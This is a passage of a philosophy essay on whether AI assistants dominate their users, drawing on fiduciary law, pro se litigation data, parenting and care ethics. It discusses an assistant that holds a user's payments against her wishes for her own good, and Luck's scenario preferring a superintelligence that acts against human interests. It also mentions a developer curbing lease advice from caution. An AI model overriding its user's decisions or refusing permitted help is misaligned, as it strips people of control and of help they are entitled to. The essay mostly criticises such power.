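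Lange places the duties on the developer instead of the assistant, because the developer controls the assistant's training, personality and memory and can revise them at any time. Power alone doesn't make the developer a fiduciary, just as it doesn't make an employer one, so Pettit's generous boss would owe no such duty. Lange also requires an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, which a developer can give through design. An assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, regardless of the terms of service. On Lange's account, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used and personalised for months would ordinarily meet this condition.

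The developer would then have four duties. Loyalty would require it to shield decisions about users from its interest in keeping them engaged, and to stop the conflicted activity if it couldn't. Care would require it to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Candour would require it to tell users about material changes in advance, give its reasons, and allow them time to adjust. Good faith would require it to justify revisions by purposes consistent with the relationship users had invested in, and to meet a higher standard when it made a change mainly because it thought the change was good for them.

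By Lange's standard, OpenAI could hardly have withdrawn GPT-4o without a transition period, as it did in August 2025, but it could still have withdrawn the model after proper notice. Lange also recognises that the duty of care gives a developer more power over users, because it has to watch users more closely to find harms they can't see.

Legislators have enacted little of this. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires certain data intermediaries, which help people manage how other organisations use their data, to act in those people's best interests. Benthall and Shekman say the Act creates a new fiduciary role. The intermediary may not use the data for other purposes, or make its prices depend on how much a customer uses its other services. The Act probably doesn't apply to Ana's assistant, which uses her data but doesn't mainly arrange for others to have it. In the United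 States, federal and state bills have proposed broader duties of loyalty. Serwin and colleagues report that the country still has no comprehensive national data protection law, and think one is unlikely soon.

### Can loyalty make power non-arbitrary?

Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle defend fiduciary power on republican grounds, beginning with the state. In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2009), they argue that a state takes on a fiduciary duty when it assumes powers that nobody can resist. It must give everyone subject to those powers equal security under the rule of law, and human rights protect them from domination and from being treated as mere instruments. On this view, a legitimate government may have as much power as a despot, but only on the condition that it holds that power on behalf of the people.

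In *Liberty in Loyalty*, Criddle extends the argument to trustees and other private fiduciaries. He argues that the duty of loyalty exists mainly to prevent domination, rather than to deter harmful opportunism, as is usually thought. His best evidence is the no-conflict rule, which forbids a trustee to profit from a deal even if it also benefits the beneficiary. This would make no sense if the law's only purpose were to prevent harm, but it makes sense if the purpose is to protect beneficiaries from exposure to someone else's power, since they are exposed even when the deal turns out well.

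Some lawyers consider this too strict. Langbein (2005) argues in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that the rule requiring a trustee to act solely in the beneficiary's interest is unsound. According to Jotwell, reformers have had some success in getting American law to permit conflicted transactions that are in the beneficiary's best interests. Criddle opposes the change for much the same reason that republicans refuse to excuse a kindly master. But the reformers' success weakens his claim to describe existing law, since a growing part of it no longer follows his theory.

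A well-enforced duty of loyalty would give Ana a protection that the kindly master's slaves lack, because her developer's loyalty would no longer depend on its goodwill. If the developer began holding payments to steer her towards its own savings account, a court could undo the transactions and take the profits. Republicans demand this kind of external protection, and the duty would provide it at least against a developer that starts to serve itself.

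The idealised assistant, however, has no conflict of interest and makes no secret profit. It holds Ana's deposit on a flat loyally and after careful thought. Criddle (2017), in *The Method In Fiduciary Law's Mixed Messages*, acknowledges that American courts rarely set aside a fiduciary's decision unless they find an unauthorised conflict or a flagrant abuse of power. He thinks how far courts defer should depend on whether the fiduciary was entrusted with the decision and whether the fiduciary or the court is better placed to make it. Ana's terms entrust the assistant with deciding which payments she will regret. A court following Criddle would therefore defer strongly to the assistant, and fiduciary law would protect Ana least in the case that the benevolent master objection is about.

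Criddle's republican reason for this deference is that a judge who replaced a trustee's decision with his own could expose the beneficiary to a more arbitrary power than the trustee's. This is persuasive when a trustee has to choose between two sound investments for a child. It is much less persuasive in Ana's case, because the court could let her decide instead of choosing between the assistant's judgement and its own.

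### Regulated benevolence

Critics can say that a duty the user cannot enforce merely regulates the master's benevolence. The League of Nations' mandates offer some support for this. In 1919, the League's Covenant described the well-being of peoples in former German and Ottoman territories as "a sacred trust of civilisation", and the League put those territories under the control of Britain, France and other powers. The inhabitants could send petitions, but they couldn't dismiss the governments that held them in trust. Fox-Decent and Criddle could reply that a government which ruled people against their interests would be breaching its duty, but the inhabitants would still have needed someone to stop it.

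A duty written into law doesn't guarantee protection either. *Pernicious Loyalty* describes how judges can leave a duty of loyalty unchanged but enforce it less strictly, for instance through the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to most decisions by company directors. An assistant's users would also find it hard to discover a breach. Lange points out that they can't inspect the developer's training data, tests or plans for revision, so they can't verify that it is acting in their interests.

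Lange proposes that developers keep records of why they made decisions that affect users, and that reviewers with no commercial ties to the developers check the monitoring and be free to publish what they find. These measures would make disloyalty easier to detect, but Lange intends them as a design for developers' organisations that complements regulation, not as a legal remedy for individuals. A developer that adopted them voluntarily could also abandon them, so a republican would want a law to prevent this.

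Ana might not have to enforce the law herself. Most patients never sue their doctors, and they benefit from a licensing body that can act without them. If a regulator reliably made developers loyal under public rules, a republican who accepts Lovett's procedural account could say that the duty had ended the domination. On the interest-tracking account, the regulator would also have to use Ana's own view of her interests. On the control account, even an excellent regulator wouldn't be enough if it protected an assistant's right to overrule her. Davis's *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law* quotes Hanoch Dagan, a legal theorist who thinks that many fiduciary relationships enhance autonomy, conceding that they don't always do so.

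The lawyer's duties are therefore a better model for Ana's assistant than the trustee's. It would warn her, follow her instructions about her own money and stop acting for her when she dismissed it. She can't give instructions about everything, so an enforceable fiduciary duty of loyalty would still be useful alongside this control. It would cover the many small choices she never notices, though to make them the assistant would still need some idea of what was good for her.

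## Could an assistant with such power still leave its user freer overall?

Ana's landlord, employer and doctor also have power over her. If the assistant made her depend less on their goodwill, she might be freer with it than without it, even if it could hold her payments at will.

Pettit's theory allows for this. In *Republicanism*, he treats non-domination as a good for the state to promote, rather than a rule that nobody may ever break. A state may therefore give police officers new powers if those powers remove more domination than they create. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit says non-domination varies in intensity and extent. A tenant might become much more secure against her landlord in a few matters, or slightly more secure in many.

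These gains and losses have no common unit, so it is hard to say how many held payments would cancel out protection from one wrongful eviction. Adding up freedom across people creates another problem, because an assistant that protected a million tenants could pass the test while giving homeowners a new master and nothing in return.

### Checking what a landlord says

Suppose Ana's landlord tells her that he can keep her deposit because she painted a wall. If this is false and she believes him, he has interfered with her choice by misrepresenting an option. An assistant that reads her lease and explains the law takes away much of his power to mislead her. Similarly, an employee can check his manager's claim that part-time staff get no holiday pay, and a patient can ask about alternatives to the operation her surgeon recommends. But the landlord can still change the locks, the manager can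 still withhold the pay, and the patient still needs a doctor to treat her. Information protects them from this kind of power only if they can act on it, for example by going to court or finding another doctor.

American court records provide some evidence of people using AI in this way. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The share in which people represented themselves was about 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases, which need more expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

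TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer Now the Courts Are Drowning* gives second-hand figures that are closer to the cases of the employee and the tenant. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, and their suits under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination, rose 69% in the first nine months of that year.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still attribute too much to AI and calls detection software a suspect research method. It also defends people who turn to the one resource they can afford.

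More people are suing, but they don't seem to be winning more often. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers in two large categories of federal cases. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting cited more law, but their plaintiffs were no more likely to win. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson therefore distinguishes access to drafting from effective access to a remedy. A landlord has little reason to fear a tenant's complaint if he expects a court to dismiss it.

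Even so, if more people sue and the same proportion get something, more people get something. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers still win fewer than 1% of cases, but the share of their cases that settle has risen from about 20% to about 23%. Cohen-Sasson found that they now file an average of 6,423 suits a quarter, up from 4,152. These figures suggest that settlements have risen from about 830 a quarter to about 1,480, although the two sources may not cover quite the same cases and some settlements will be poor ones. More of the poorest plaintiffs now sue, but they make up a smaller share of the total. The share with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

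Litigants' experiences with AI vary widely. The Independent reports that Lynn White, a tenant who had fallen behind on payments for her mobile home, lost her first case with a court-appointed lawyer. She then represented herself on appeal, using AI for research and drafting, and overturned the eviction notice, which saved her more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. But a Missouri court fined another litigant $10,000 for briefs with citations that AI had invented, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*.

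Most disputes with landlords go to state courts, which federal records don't cover. Stanford University (2026) estimates that 75% of the 20 million civil cases in state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. Low-income tenants in New York have a right to a free lawyer when they face eviction, but up to half still come to court without one, according to a legal aid attorney quoted in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts*. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles Superior Court plan to test AI error checks and other tools in eviction cases. Their trials should show more clearly than a count of lawsuits whether these tools protect tenants.

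None of this help requires an assistant that can hold payments. White needed research and drafting, which an adviser can provide without any power over her bank account. Ana can therefore be safer from her landlord without accepting her assistant as a master. The benefits of advice can't justify the power to hold her payments. That power would have to protect her in some other way, for instance by stopping a swindler. Even then, Ana could control the holds herself.

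### Replacing an official's discretion

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automation should replace some decisions officials now make. Republicans value the rule of law because it controls the wills of the powerful, but somebody has to apply the law. An American police officer, for example, may search someone on "reasonable suspicion", a standard vague enough that the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. Pettit accepts official discretion if citizens share control of the law and can contest decisions, among other conditions. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then the person searched has been subject to the officer's will.

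Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system, besides having no will, would leave no room for discretion. People could predict its decisions, and wouldn't have to worry about its mood or show it deference. Even if selfish officials had designed it, they would have had to choose its criteria in advance and couldn't bend them for one person. But Sparks and Jayaram don't think this is enough. They also want people to have a right to contest the system's decisions, the people's representatives to put it in place, and its designers to let it consider only factors that everyone can accept.

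The argument is much weaker when the rule is a learned model that a company owns. If a bank publishes a rule that it delays payments above £1,000, Ana can plan around it. A model trained on millions of past payments to predict regret gives her no rule to look up, and the company can change the model's behaviour with an update. The argument also requires a system answerable to citizens, and the company's isn't. Sparks and Jayaram say in a footnote that their claims about blame wouldn't hold for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a prospect they considered remote at the time. An assistant that plans and chooses between tools is closer to that description, at least on Pettit's broad definition of an agent.

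A learned model could still improve on an official in one respect, because a regulator could give it the same case twice, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether the decision changed. Nobody can do that with a police officer, who would remember the first case. If a public agency owned the model, published the results of such tests and kept it unchanged between reviews, much of the argument would still hold.

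Sparks and Jayaram also admit some unease about a society run in this way. If a bank clerk refused to send Ana's rent, she could blame him, and he might feel ashamed and change his mind. She can criticise a machine, but she can't make it ashamed, and its designers can say they didn't foresee her case. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual vulnerability between people may be part of what makes a community democratic. They recognise that it doesn't prevent domination by itself, since many husbands have cared what their wives thought of them and still dominated them.

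### Luck's two futures

Luck is willing to give up some freedom for other values. He imagines two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, grows decadent on the technology it makes possible, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack.

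Luck prefers the second future, although its AI dominates humanity. He accepts rightful domination for this reason, and he calls the freedom that remains "optimal". Not every wrong would justify interference. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

In all these examples, the interference protects somebody else. A republican who wants to promote non-domination can count the aliens' freedom as well as ours, and may find less domination in the second future than in the first. She can then agree with Luck about which future is better without valuing freedom any less. The examples also do little to justify an assistant holding Ana's deposit on a motorcycle for her own good. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

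### What parents may do

Luck also appeals to child-rearing, a familiar case of benevolent power held by someone who knows better. He cites Gheaus (2020), who argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents as we know them, even loving ones, dominate their children. They decide where a child lives and whom she sees, and can dismiss a nanny she has come to depend on. Gheaus judges this power by whether it tracks the child's interests, because a young child lacks the authority to control her own upbringing.

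She doesn't think anyone could remove all of this domination without harming children, because parents have to make many quick decisions and children need an intimacy with them that constant monitoring would destroy. She concludes that republicans should keep the domination to a minimum. Her main proposal is to end parents' "monopoly of care", so that they could no longer keep other suitable adults away from a child except for the child's own sake. Every child would have lasting relationships with other carers, perhaps through compulsory day care or a secular kind of godparent. A child whose parents neglected her could then turn to an adult she already knew.

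By this standard, an assistant that discouraged Ana from consulting her friends or a rival assistant would have more power than even a parent should. Gheaus tolerates some domination because close monitoring can spoil the intimacy of a family. That reason doesn't apply to an assistant that pays bills, since Ana loses no intimacy if her bank checks every hold.

Such power is harder to justify over adults than over children. A young child can't authorise her upbringing and can't leave all her carers without great harm, but Ana can give instructions about her money, withdraw them and manage without an assistant. Gheaus also wants children to make more of their own choices as they grow up, whereas Ana's assistant might hold her payments for the rest of her life.

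An assistant's greater intelligence doesn't seem enough to justify its power over Ana, even if it is as far ahead of her as a parent is of a child. Luck mentions that one could argue from this comparison in the case of a superintelligence, but doesn't do so himself. A distinguished economist may know far more about money than Ana does, but that gives him no right to hold her rent. The better test is whether she can make such decisions herself, and she doesn't lose that ability when somebody builds a more intelligent machine. Gheaus's standard suits adults who have lost that ability, temporarily or permanently, through mental illness. Giving an assistant some power over payments might be justified for a man with advanced dementia, provided other people could check what it did.

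### Is every carer a master?

Some feminist philosophers think that republicans make caring relationships look suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Marilyn Friedman, who points out that a carer always has the capacity to do harm. Someone who cleans a wound could infect it, and someone who helps a frail man up the stairs could throw him down. Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Eva Kittay's view that carers dominate only when they abuse their power would also imply that a good carer does not dominate.

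Pettit accepts part of the charge, since his theory implies that caring and uncaring parents alike would dominate their children in a state of nature. But carers live under laws against abuse, which check their power and which most good carers would welcome. Gheaus adds that adults make themselves vulnerable to the people they love. She thinks it can be reasonable to accept some domination for the sake of love, particularly since adults can leave.

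Friedman and Kittay defend relationships between people, and Ana would lose none of these if her assistant lost its power to hold payments. An assistant might also make some people less dependent on their carers. A blind man whose assistant reads him his letters and orders his shopping doesn't have to stay on good terms with a carer who bullies him.

### Many users and few developers

All these people may end up relying on the same few companies. Suppose three million tenants rent from 300,000 landlords, so that a bad landlord can harm about ten of them. If the tenants divide equally between three assistants, each developer has a million of them as users. Each tenant may depend on her assistant only slightly, because she can ignore its advice. But if one developer stopped its assistant from answering questions about leases, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, a million tenants would lose that help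 on the same day. Their landlords would gain power over them without doing anything. Developers are already cautious about such questions, and the New York State Bar Association notes that AI tools carry warnings against relying on them for legal advice unless a qualified person confirms it.

We could miss this risk, like that of a bad update, if we looked at only one tenant at a time. The landlords would probably also use the same three assistants, so a developer could favour one side in very many disputes.

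In the article that Gheaus quotes, Pettit observes that someone can gain dominating power simply by being "the only doctor or police officer around". Gheaus's remedy for children would also help tenants, who need several sources of help that can't shut one another out. Legal aid lawyers, tenants' unions and court-run tools could advise a tenant whose assistant had stopped helping her, as long as they didn't depend on the same developers' models.
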